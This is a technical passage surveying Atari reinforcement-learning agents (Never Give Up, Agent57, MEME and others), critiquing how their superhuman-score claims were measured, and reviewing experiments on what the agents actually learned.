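Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested this in a maze with no game reward, where each piece of wall randomly changed colour at every step. The agent learned to follow each corridor as far as it could before backtracking, often for a few dozen steps, to an unexplored branch. When the researchers replaced $f$ with an untrained network, the agent learned to avoid the walls, since touching one ended the game, but it did not explore. It could earn the novelty reward by moving back and forth between two squares, because the changing colours made every moment look new.

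An agent that relied on random network distillation alone failed in the same way. That method solves the problem of unpredictable events, but not that of images that never repeat.

The full agent is built on R2D2. It learns 32 policies with a single network, and their weights on the novelty bonus range from 0 to 0.3. Only the policy with weight 0 counts towards the final result. After 35 billion frames, this policy averaged 10,400 points at Montezuma's Revenge and 8,400 at Pitfall!. In Pitfall!, the agent explored 46 rooms per game on average and crossed 14 before it reached its first treasure. It was the first agent to score in Pitfall! without human demonstrations, hand-designed features or saved states.

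| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-count bonus | 6,600 in one run | not given | 100 million frames |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | −3 | 2 billion frames, sticky actions throughout |
| Go-Explore (2019) | 43,763 | no treasure found | Saved states in training, sticky actions in tests |
| Go-Explore (2019) with game-specific information | 666,474 | 59,494 | Same as above |
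| Never Give Up | 10,400 | 8,400 | 35 billion frames, no sticky actions |
| Human average | 4,753 | 6,464 | |

The table shows that Pitfall! was the harder test, since every method that scored there either used extra information or measured novelty within each game. The conditions differ too much to rank the methods by these results.

The long-term factor hurt performance at Pitfall! but helped at Montezuma's Revenge. A simpler agent with a single policy and no long-term factor averaged 15,200 at the first game but only 3,000 at the second. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues offer three guesses about Pitfall!. Many of its rooms look alike, so a new room may earn little extra reward. The on-screen timer may make old rooms look new. Random network distillation may also draw the agent towards danger, as it did with the skulls. They did not test these guesses separately.

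In some games, seeking novelty is almost the same as playing well. Agents trained on the novelty bonus alone averaged above the human level across five games with frequent rewards (Pong, Q\*bert, Breakout, Space Invaders and Beam Rider), so a high score is weak evidence that an agent was trained to pursue the score. But seeking novelty can also conflict with winning. With a single policy that always included the bonus, the agent lost at Pong by 9.4 points on average, whereas the full agent won by 19.6.

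### Agent57: 32 policies and a way to choose among them

Never Give Up beat the reference human on 51 of the 57 games. It fell short on Skiing and Solaris, where rewards depend on actions taken much earlier, and did no better than random play on Surround, a game R2D2 had mastered. It also gave each of its 32 policies an equal share of play, even if the policy was no use in that game.

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) kept the bonus and the 32 policies but widened the range of discount factors. The policy with no bonus has a discount factor of 0.9999, and the policy with the largest bonus weight (0.3) has a discount factor of 0.99. Eight policies have discount factors between 0.997 and 0.9999 and give the bonus almost no weight, so they differ mainly in how far ahead they value rewards. The policies that explore more look less far ahead because the bonus arrives at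 every step.

Agent57 uses separate networks for the game's reward and the bonus. For policy $j$, it adds their estimates:

$$Q_j(x,a) = Q_j^{e}(x,a) + \beta_j\, Q_j^{i}(x,a)$$

Both networks learn from the same recorded play, and both estimate what follows when the agent takes the actions with the highest total. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues prove that in principle this gives the same values as a single network trained on the combined reward, so any improvement comes from making the values easier to learn.

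They demonstrated the difference with a task called random coin. An agent starts at a random place in an empty room of 15 × 15 squares and has 200 steps to find a coin, which is worth 1 point and ends the game. A policy trained only to earn the point should walk straight to the coin. A policy with a large bonus weight should avoid the coin and visit all the other squares. When a single network learned both, the point-seeking policy failed more and more often as the researchers raised the bonus weight, because the network had to represent bonus values much larger than the coin's. With separate networks, that policy kept finding the coin over a far wider range of weights.

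The same conflict occurs in Surround, where trapping the opponent earns a point and starts a new round, while wandering keeps producing new positions. Never Give Up with separate networks averaged 9.8 there, close to the maximum of 10.

#### The bandit

To decide which policy to run, Agent57 uses a bandit algorithm, a rule for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs are unknown. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. At the start of each game, the algorithm usually picks the policy with the largest value of

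$$\hat\mu_j + \sqrt{\frac{1}{N_j}}$$

where $\hat\mu_j$ is the average game score of policy $j$ over its recent games and $N_j$ is the number of those games. Suppose one policy has averaged 9.0 over 25 games of Surround, and another scored 8.5 in its only game. Their totals are 9.2 and 9.5, so the algorithm tries the less familiar policy again.

The second term is never more than 1 for a policy with at least one recent game, so it hardly matters in games with scores in the thousands. But half the time, the program picks one of the 32 policies at random. It counts only the last 160 games (an appendix table gives 90), because the policies change as the agent learns and old scores soon become misleading. In 160 games, each policy gets two or three random tries on average.

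Each of the 256 actors runs its own bandit because, as in Ape-X, their exploration rates differ, and the best policy for an actor that rarely acts at random may not suit one that does so often. The bandit compares policies by game score, without bonus or discounting, so it chooses an exploratory policy more often only if that policy scores well.

#### A longer training window

R2D2 trained its recurrent layer on windows of 80 steps, or about five seconds of play, and Agent57 doubled this to 160. Learning was slower at first with the longer window but more stable later. The largest effect was on Solaris, where Agent57 averaged 44,200 with the longer window and 17,254 with the shorter one.

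### Skiing and the weight of a distant reward

In Skiing, the player races downhill through a series of gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the final time. According to Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, the only reward is a penalty at the end, proportional to the time taken. An agent that misses an early gate is therefore not penalized for it until the run is over.

The discount factor determines how much that delayed information matters. At 15 decisions a second, 500 steps take 33 seconds. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away keeps $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7%, of its weight. The five-second penalty then counts for 0.03 seconds, which the network's errors can easily mask. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the reward keeps 95% of its weight and the penalty counts for 4.8 seconds.

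A low discount factor has a stranger effect when the reward is a penalty at the end, because delaying the penalty makes it look smaller to the agent. The table shows how an agent with accurate values would rate two runs at the start, both without missed gates.

| Discount factor | Weight of a reward 500 steps away | Discounted penalty, 40-second run | Discounted penalty, 100-second run |
|---|---|---|---|
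| 0.99 | 0.7% | 0.1 seconds | 0.00003 seconds |
| 0.997 | 22% | 6.6 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 0.9999 | 95% | 37.7 seconds | 86.1 seconds |

With a discount factor of 0.99 or 0.997, the slow run looks better to the agent than the fast one, and the agent has a reason to hurry only at 0.9999. This may explain why MuZero, with a discount factor of 0.997, scored −29,968 at Skiing, worse than the −17,098 of random play. The *Agent57* paper does not make this argument.

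High discount factors also make learning harder, because the agent has to predict the sum of rewards over a much longer period. Its targets vary more and errors build up further. In the earlier example of overestimation, a constant bias made estimates 49.5 too high at a discount factor of 0.99. The same bias would make them about 5,000 too high at 0.9999.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues gave a version of R2D2 a fixed discount factor of 0.9999 and found that it became very unstable across the full set of games. In their table, it averaged −4,596 at Skiing, slightly worse than the human's −4,337, although they write that it beat the human. A version with a longer training window and the usual discount factor did far worse, at −10,784. The bandit lets Agent57 use 0.9999 where it helps and lower values elsewhere.

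### Which parts Agent57 needed

The researchers tested reduced versions on ten difficult games:

| Game | Human | Separate networks, no bandit | Bandit, single network | Agent57 with 80-step window | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,927 | 151,082 | 249,007 | 244,492 | 300,510 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 32.9 | 26.4 | 32.9 | 32.6 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 11,540 | 7,620 | 7,967 | 9,352 |
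| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 15,195 | 2,980 | 16,403 | 18,756 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 21.0 | 20.7 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 63,953 | 43,823 | 80,582 | 79,716 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −19,818 | −4,052 | −4,279 | −4,203 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 44,771 | 43,964 | 17,254 | 44,200 |
| Surround | 6.5 | 9.8 | −7.6 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 3,249 | 2,228 | 2,577 | 2,624 |

Without the bandit and the wider range of discount factors that came with it, the agent did worse than random play at Skiing. Without separate networks, it scored below the human at Freeway, Pitfall!, Private Eye and Surround. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues write that every improvement was necessary to reach the human level consistently. The average scores don't support this for the longer window, because the version with the 80-step window also beat the human on all ten games, though only narrowly at Skiing.

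The bandit also helped without any exploration bonus. A version of R2D2 that used it only to choose a discount factor beat the human on 54 of the 57 games, up from 52. The three it missed were Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, where the main difficulty is finding a reward. Researchers had often grouped Skiing and Solaris with these three, but those two games needed a better choice of discount factor rather than an exploration bonus.

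The full agent passed the human level on 51 games within its first 5 billion frames, or about 2.6 years of continuous play. Games that require a lot of exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, took longer. Skiing came last, after 78 billion frames, or 41 years. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues attribute this to the high discount factor, which makes returns so variable that the agent needs much more data.

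### Which policies it chose

Agent57 added the ability to choose how much to explore and how far ahead to value rewards, for each game and at each stage of training. The researchers recorded which of the 32 policies scored best during training. In Skiing, the agent soon settled on a high discount factor. In Gravitar, Crazy Climber, Beam Rider and James Bond, exploratory policies with low discount factors did best at first, while policies that valued distant rewards and gave little weight to the bonus did best later.

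*Agent57*, DeepMind's post about the agent (Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues, 2020), says this mechanism helps the agent "to know when to explore and when to exploit". That is a generous description of a rule that compares recent scores. The bandit chooses once, before each game, and keeps that choice until the game ends, so it cannot switch to exploring when the agent enters an unfamiliar room. Any such change within a game has to come from the policy itself.

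In Hero, policies with a large bonus weight and a low discount factor generally did best throughout training. Agent57 averaged 114,736 points, more than twice the 49,340 of the R2D2 version that had the bandit but no bonus. Seeking novelty evidently produced higher scores than training on the game's rewards alone. Similarly, in Montezuma's Revenge, Never Give Up's most exploratory policy had outscored its policy trained only on the game's rewards. Its developers' explanation was that an agent must enter the second level to score more than about 16,000 points, and that doing so takes a long series of moves that earn nothing at the time and sometimes cannot be undone.

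The paper says very little about the agent's strategy in each game. It reports scores and the settings that produced them, and DeepMind released videos of four games, but nobody describes what the agent did in Hero to score another 65,000 points. In Skiing, its average of −4,203 is between the human's score and the best possible, −3,272. The paper doesn't say whether the agent lost the remaining time by missing gates or by skiing slowly. Agent57 scores higher in Solaris with a longer training window, but the paper doesn't explain what the agent does differently.

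Averaging over several training runs can also hide a strategy that only one agent found. On Tutankham, Agent57's six runs averaged 2,355 points with a standard deviation of 3,421. One run with about 10,000 points and five with about 800 would produce those figures. If that is what happened, one agent found a strategy that scored more than ten times as much as the others, and the paper does not mention it.

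## What "above human on all 57 games" measured, and how much play it took

Agent57 beat the human reference score on every game in the Atari set, but other agents had higher average scores. The table gives the human-normalised results that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues published. The R2D2 version with a bandit could choose its discount factor.

| | Agent57 | R2D2 | R2D2 with bandit | Never Give Up | MuZero |
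|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games above human | 57 | 52 | 54 | 51 | 51 |
| Mean | 4,766% | 4,622% | 5,462% | 3,422% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 1,936% | 2,358% | 1,360% | 2,382% |
| Capped mean | 100.0% | 94.3% | 96.9% | 95.1% | 89.9% |
| 5th percentile | 117% | 50% | 93% | 64% | 0.03% |

MuZero has the highest mean and median, and the lowest capped mean. Its own designers reported somewhat lower figures, but these also exceed Agent57's.

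A few games with very high scores dominate the mean. MuZero's score of 27,469% at Beam Rider adds 482 percentage points to its mean across the 57 games. Reaching the human level at Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored zero, would have added less than 2 points.

The capped mean counts every score above 100% as 100% and every score below zero as zero. MuZero falls ten points short of 100% because of six games: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Skiing, Solaris and Venture. It reached 22% of the human level at Private Eye and less than 4% at the others. The capped mean suits the claim Agent57's designers made about generality, but Fan objects that it hides how far an agent exceeds the human level.

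Even the count of games above human can be misleading. The 51 games on which MuZero scored above human include Tennis, where it averaged 0, as some of DQN's successors had. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reports that agents learn to do nothing in Tennis, for example by not serving, which would also give a score of 0.

### Scores taken at their peak

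Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues averaged Agent57's scores over six training runs and reported the highest average reached during training. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, point out that the best score seen during training is a biased estimate. If an agent's true average stays at 100 and random measurement errors have a standard deviation of 5, the highest of 100 independent measurements will be about 113. Q-learning overestimates values because it also takes the maximum of noisy estimates.

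A peak score also doesn't show whether an agent learned to play well and then forgot how. Machado and colleagues recommend reporting the average score over the last 100 games of training instead.

This bias makes little difference where Agent57 scored many times the human's total. It could matter in Skiing, where Agent57 led the human by only 134 points. The standard deviation across the six runs was 608 points, more than four times the lead, so some runs probably scored below the human.

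### How good was the human?

The professional tester whose scores were the human reference for DQN had practised each game for about two hours. Toromanoff and colleagues call the usual reference a beginner's score and propose comparing agents with human world records instead, which they collected from the website Twin Galaxies in July 2019. On the usual scale, where the reference human is 100%, the median record is about 4,400%.

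| Game | Human reference | Agent57 | World record | Agent57 relative to reference | Agent57 relative to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 9,352 | 1,219,200 | 197% | 0.8% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 63,994 | 290,090 | 959% | 22% |
| Crazy Climber | 35,829 | 565,910 | 219,900 | 2,216% | 265% |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −4,203 | −3,272 | 101% | 93% |

In the last two columns, 0% is random play. The reference human reached about 92% of the record level at Skiing but only 0.4% at Montezuma's Revenge, so "human level" means very different amounts of skill in different games. Agent57 narrowly beat the human at Skiing and doubled the human score at Montezuma's Revenge, but the Skiing result is arguably more impressive.

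Toromanoff and colleagues list records for 54 of the 57 games. Agent57 beat the record in 15 of them and equalled it in Boxing. Fan, who had records for all 57 games, counted at least 35 that the leading agents of the time had not broken. Rainbow was much further behind, and in half the games it got less than 5% of the way from random play to the record.

World records are also a flawed standard, because people set them over several hours of play, while Agent57's games ended after 30 minutes. In games such as Atlantis, where a good agent never dies, the score is roughly proportional to the time allowed. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore recommend removing the time limit and stopping a game only after five minutes without a reward. Fan would keep the 30-minute limit, because in games such as Kangaroo an agent can loop forever.

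The emulator can also make a record unreachable. Toromanoff and colleagues found that in Asterix, Defender and Video Pinball, it subtracts a million points whenever the score reaches a million. An agent that plays Asterix almost perfectly can therefore end with any score below a million. The record on Video Pinball is 89 million, so Agent57's score of 992,341 is weak evidence of how far it was from the best human play.

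Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues accept that the reference may underestimate what people can do, but they defend it as a standard of "reasonable performance" and say that agents remain far from optimal in some games. Their defence seems right for the question they were asking, because an agent that beats a moderately practised person at all 57 games with the same settings has shown unusual breadth. But "superhuman" suggests a comparison with the best players, as in AlphaGo's matches, and Agent57 fell short of that standard in most of the games.

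### Memorised games and sticky actions

Because the original Atari emulator is deterministic, an agent can score well by repeating a memorised list of actions without reacting to the screen.

Machado and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a program called the Brute. It records the action sequences it has tried, follows the best one found so far, and occasionally takes a random action to look for something better. In an earlier test, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

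Their remedy is sticky actions, in which the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action at every frame. An agent that watches the screen can adjust to these short delays, but a memorised list of actions can't. If each decision calls for a new action, a list of 100 decisions runs without a delay about once in three trillion attempts.

Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames with and without sticky actions:

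| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's scores collapsed, while DQN's hardly changed. DQN had evidently learned to respond to what was on the screen, at least in these five games.

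Later agents' scores fell more. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) found in *Dopamine* that sticky actions usually lowered scores for both DQN and Rainbow but left Rainbow ahead. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under Machado and colleagues' full rules, its median score fell from 4.2% to 2.6% of the record level. Under those rules, the agent also gets no signal when it loses a life and must choose among all 18 actions, so sticky actions may account for only part of the drop. The drop was almost as large as Rainbow's advantage over DQN when both trained under the same rules.

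Agent57 trained and played without sticky actions. Its games started with a random delay, which varied the opening, but were deterministic after that. The best evidence that its scores don't depend on memorised sequences comes from a later agent built from Agent57. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) reports that this agent got similar results with and without sticky actions.

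### From 41 years of play to 75 days

To outscore the human tester on every game, Agent57 needed 41 years of play, about 180,000 times the tester's two hours of practice. Its 256 actors played in parallel, so the training took far less calendar time. Fan puts the full training run at 100 billion frames, or 52.7 years of play, longer than Atari games had existed. Fan argues that a superhuman agent should also learn efficiently, and proposes a limit of 200 million frames, the amount DQN trained on.

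Kapturowski and colleagues' agent, MEME, passed the human score on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or 75 days of play. The "200x" in their title compares this with the 78 billion frames Agent57 needed. That ratio depends heavily on Skiing, because it was Agent57's slowest game. MEME needed 721 times less play there. The median reduction across the games was 35-fold, and the smallest was 9-fold, on Road Runner.

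MEME kept Agent57's exploration bonus, 32 policies and bandit. Most of its changes let the agent learn more from each step of play without becoming unstable.

The most important change was in how MEME used the target network, the older copy of the weights that DQN had needed for stability. Targets from an old copy are out of date, so value estimates are slow to reflect a rare reward. MEME calculates its targets with the current network and uses the old copy only as a check. It ignores an update if the current estimate is already far from the old copy's estimate and the update would push it further away. For example, if the old estimate is 10, the current one is 13, and the permitted gap is 2, MEME would skip a target of 15 but learn from a target of 9. When the researchers removed this check and went back to targets from the old copy, performance fell more than when they removed any other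 component.

MEME also trains all 32 policies on every piece of experience, whereas Agent57 trained only the policy that had produced it. The policies' values differ greatly in size, so MEME divides each policy's errors by their typical size to keep the largest from dominating training. It trains on each step about six times on average.

MEME's targets can also include rewards from further ahead. Agent57's method often stopped counting later rewards when the recorded action differed from the one the agent would now choose, while MEME keeps counting if the recorded action was nearly as good as the best one. This helped most in games with rare or long-delayed rewards.

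In MEME, a separate output learns to imitate the actions the network rates highest, which smooths out changes in those ratings from one update to the next. MEME also uses a deeper network and shares most of it between the game's reward and the exploration bonus, for which Agent57 had needed separate networks.

Kapturowski and colleagues tuned MEME's settings on eight games that included Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Skiing, Solaris and Surround. Earlier agents had failed on these five, so MEME's success on them is weaker evidence of generality than success on games left out of the tuning would be. The number of games above human level still remained 57 when the researchers repeatedly picked three of the six training runs at random.

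MEME's ranking also depends on the measure used. After 200 million frames, it beat the human on 54 games and had a median score of 848%. A version of MuZero with the same amount of play beat the human on only 49 games but had a higher median, 1,006%. MEME needed far less play than Agent57 to beat the human on all 57 games, but its median after a billion frames was 1,185%, well below Agent57's 1,933%.

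### Two hours of play on 26 games

A separate test, Atari 100k, gives agents about as much practice as the human tester had. An agent gets 100,000 decisions, or 400,000 frames, which is just under two hours of play. The test uses 26 games, so its averages can't be compared directly with averages over all 57.

EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues developed from MuZero in 2021, had a mean of 194% and a median of 109% on this test. Its main addition was training the predicted hidden states to match those the network computes from the real screens that follow. BBF, which Max Schwarzer and colleagues presented in 2023, reached about human level on average without a model or search. It combined a larger network with many updates per step and periodic partial resets of the weights.

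These agents needed roughly a thousandth of MEME's play, but they played an easier selection of games. Kapturowski and colleagues argue that such a small budget encourages researchers to focus on games where exploration is easy. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an agent limited to 100,000 decisions might never find the first key.

### A learning rule found by machine

People designed the update rules of all these agents, from Q-learning's target to MEME's check on large changes. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a program find the rule instead. An agent normally learns by reducing a loss that its designers wrote. Here a second neural network, the meta-network, calculates the loss from the agent's predictions and rewards.

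The meta-network starts with random weights, so agents trained with it learn nothing useful at first. The program uses it to train a large population of agents, each in its own game, and measures how well they do. It then adjusts the meta-network in the direction that would have improved their performance, and repeats the process. The agents also make extra predictions whose meaning nobody specifies in advance. Oh and colleagues found that some of these came to carry information about upcoming large rewards and how varied the agent's future choices would be.

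Oh and colleagues found one version of the rule, Disco57, by training on the 57 Atari games. Because those games shaped the rule, results elsewhere are better evidence that it is general. They also used Disco57, unchanged, to train agents on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and on the three-dimensional tasks of DMLab-30. They found a second version, Disco103, by training on all three sets, and tested it further on benchmarks that included the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They report that the rules matched or beat leading hand-designed methods on several of these benchmarks, and that discovery worked better when the training games were more varied and complex.

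The rule carries over only a way of learning, so each new agent still has to learn its game. The experience used to find the rule is separate from what a new agent needs, and a fair comparison with the tester's two hours would have to specify which of the two is counted.

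## What Atari agents had learned: experiments from 2016 to 2026

Scores measure how well an agent plays, but not what it responds to on the screen. Researchers have suggested, for example, that an agent aims at a tunnel, follows the ball or avoids nearby enemies. Most of these explanations came from watching an agent play while examining its network. A few researchers then tested them by changing the game and found that several of the most natural explanations were wrong or much too general.

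### How a saliency map is made

Much of the evidence for these explanations came from saliency maps. A saliency map is a picture of the game with coloured patches over the parts that most affect the network's output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, describe four kinds:

- **Jacobian maps** measure how strongly the output would react to a tiny change in each pixel.
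- **Perturbation maps** blur one small region at a time and measure how much the output changes.
- **Object maps** do the same but cover a whole object, such as an enemy, with the background colour.
- **Attention maps** use weights that some networks calculate for each region of the screen as part of their normal operation.

Suppose a Pong network gives "up" a score of 2.0 and "down" a score of 0.5. If blurring the ball changes these scores to 0.8 and 0.9, the map marks the ball brightly. An empty corner stays dark if blurring it changes the original scores by only 0.01.

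The map shows that the ball matters, but not whether the network uses the ball's height, direction or merely its presence. Blurring also creates screens that never occur in the game, and training doesn't guarantee how a network will respond to them.

### 46 claims, three with further evidence

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour, in 11 of the papers, that relied on saliency maps. All 46 were claims that the agent was focusing on the map's bright areas, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further evidence. The other 43 include Wang and colleagues' claim that, in Enduro, the advantage branch of their dueling network responded mainly to cars immediately ahead.

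Some of the claims are hard to test. Zahavy and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2018 that an Enduro agent "celebrates in advance". They based this on its map, which shifted from the cars to the mileage counter shortly before the agent reached the day's target. It is unclear what experiment could disprove the Enduro claim.

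Nikulin and colleagues gave different explanations for the tunnels that two of their agents dug in Breakout. They thought one agent treated shooting through a finished tunnel as a good strategy. They wrote of the other that "it simply strikes wherever it has managed to strike already". We cannot tell from a tunnel alone which explanation is right.

The three claims backed by further evidence all describe something an agent had failed to learn. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that their Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for air, and in test games it died mainly from suffocation. Annasamy and Sycara added a pellet next to a route that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had often taken, and the agent went past without eating it. They also turned a triangular formation of Space Invaders enemies upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left, as it had in training, and failed to clear them.

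### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

The idea that agents aim at tunnels became famous with DQN. Atrey and colleagues tested it on an agent they trained with A2C, a policy-gradient method that also learns to estimate values. The agent had a convolutional network like DQN's but learned differently.

When a Breakout screen had a tunnel through the bricks, the saliency map was bright around the tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels and send the ball into them, the map should have been just as bright around a tunnel elsewhere. The researchers tested this with ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which they could place every object where they liked.

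They mirrored the wall from left to right and, in a separate test, mirrored the wall, ball and paddle together. The bright pattern did not move with the tunnel in either test. They also slid the wall sideways in small steps, and the tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. The paddle had been on the right, so they repeated the sliding test with the ball and paddle on the far left, but the result was not a mirror image of the first.

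Mirroring everything is the most informative of these tests because it keeps the ball, paddle and tunnel in the same relation to each other. The best move in a mirrored position is the mirrored move, so an agent with a general ability to aim at tunnels should treat the two screens alike, but this agent's response depended on where the tunnel was.

The network's design makes such a result unsurprising. Convolutional filters respond to a gap wherever it is, but the next layer has separate weights for each part of the screen, so practice with a tunnel on one side may not help the network much with a tunnel on the other.

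The result is evidence against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they appear. It fits the simpler explanation that the agent had learned what to do with a tunnel in a familiar place. But Atrey and colleagues measured saliency, not where the ball went, so the agent might still have hit some of the moved tunnels. The test also cannot show what DQN had learned in 2015.

### The score and the enemies in Amidar

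In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency maps of another A2C agent nearly always highlighted the player's figure, and often highlighted the displayed score just as strongly. Zahavy and colleagues had already suspected that DQN used the score digits in Breakout, and had suggested training an agent that could not see them.

Atrey and colleagues changed the digits on the screen in four ways. They reset them to zero every few steps, replaced them with a random number every few steps, fixed them for the whole game, or started them at 3,000 and counted down. They averaged the results over 50 samples of the first 1,000 steps.

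All four changes affected the reward earned, typically by making the agent die early. The resets and the random numbers clearly made it play worse. Yet the score stayed about as bright on the maps as in normal play. The maps correctly showed that the score was important, but they gave almost no indication of when the agent's use of it would fail.

Because Amidar is deterministic, the agent could have memorised a route and used the score to tell how far along it was. Atrey and colleagues raise this as a possible explanation, but their tests do not confirm it.

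Measurements over 1,000 frames did not support an impression the researchers had also formed from watching games, that enemies were brighter when they were close to the player. That pattern would have suggested that the agent spots nearby enemies and avoids them. On the object maps, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.04.

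The perturbation maps correlated weakly with enemy distance in ordinary play (−0.19 to −0.32), but the correlation mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies. Distance had probably varied with something else that affected the maps, such as the enemies' location in the maze.

### Pong agents that follow the wrong paddle

In Pong, the agent has to move its paddle to meet the ball. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a slight delay, and the two heights have a correlation above 99%, so the opponent's paddle is nearly as good a guide as the ball itself. The paddle may be the more reliable cue, because the ball flickers on the screen.

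Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents exploit this. The researchers had built SCoBots, agents that first turn the screen into a list of objects and the relations between them, such as the distance between two paddles. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, then chooses the action, so a person can read the reason for each move. In Pong, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

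The researchers then checked whether ordinary deep networks did something similar. They tested agents trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, by making the opponent invisible without changing how it played. The agents' scores fell to about the level of random play, as did those of the SCoBots. DQN agents' scores dropped similarly. The agents also did badly in another test, in which the opponent stopped moving after returning the ball.

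Saliency maps had not revealed the problem because they marked the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. An earlier map by Greydanus and colleagues had marked little apart from the agent's own paddle, and they had inferred that the agent was overfitted to its opponent. This was close to the truth, but they did not test it.

The evidence for the SCoBots is direct because their rules are readable. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects, newly trained SCoBots could play both normal Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. The evidence for the deep networks is less specific. They clearly depended on the opponent's paddle, but they may have used the ball as well.

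### Easier games and lower scores

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for such weaknesses across many games. They built HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 altered versions of Atari games, which overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs. Most of the changes should make a game easier for people or leave it about as hard. Their main comparison used 32 altered versions of 17 games.

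The agents included DQN, three of its descendants (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO and IMPALA, which learns a policy from the play of many parallel actors. They had trained on the original games for 200 million frames with sticky actions, so they could not have relied on fixed sequences of moves. None had trained on the altered versions.

The researchers also recruited members of the public to play 15 of the games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. The researchers kept the results of 128 of the 160 people who finished. The table gives average scores on the original and altered versions.

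| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite, ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Pong, opponent stops after its shot | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
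| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

To compare games, the researchers subtracted the score of random play on each version and calculated the relative change:

$$\frac{(S_{\text{altered}} - R_{\text{altered}}) - (S_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|S_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

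Here $S$ is the agent's or person's score and $R$ is the score from random play. When the cars stopped in Freeway, the change was −77% for PPO and +99% for people.

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did clearly worse in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze and slightly worse at Bank Heist, where the change adds police cars but also raises the reward for robbing a bank. IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the other deep agents generally lost more.

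The comparison somewhat favours people. They always played the altered version last, so some of their improvement may have come from practice, and they could keep learning during those 15 minutes while the agents' networks stayed fixed. The averages are also imprecise because only eight or nine people played each game; the 95% interval for the easier version of Frostbite runs from 1,369 to 15,306. But people's practice cannot explain why the agents' scores collapsed.

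The percentages also don't show how well the agents played. After the changes, PPO still scored four times as much as people did at Space Invaders, and IMPALA scored over seven times as much at Breakout.

#### Exceptions and untested agents

IMPALA's average on the altered games stayed above the professional testers' average on the original games because it had started so far above them. The HackAtari paper suggests several possible reasons for IMPALA's performance, including its varied training data and smoother updates, but does not test them. IMPALA also has a larger network than DQN. The paper is inconsistent about whether the PPO agents, which did much worse, had a network similar to IMPALA's.

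Agents that received a list or simplified picture of the objects on the screen coped better. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, about 20%. Changes of colour hardly affected most object-based agents, but changes to how a game works still caused them serious problems. One agent that saw only the objects, with the background removed, fell from 94 to 80 at Boxing when its figure turned red, but from 33 to 0 at Freeway when the cars stopped.

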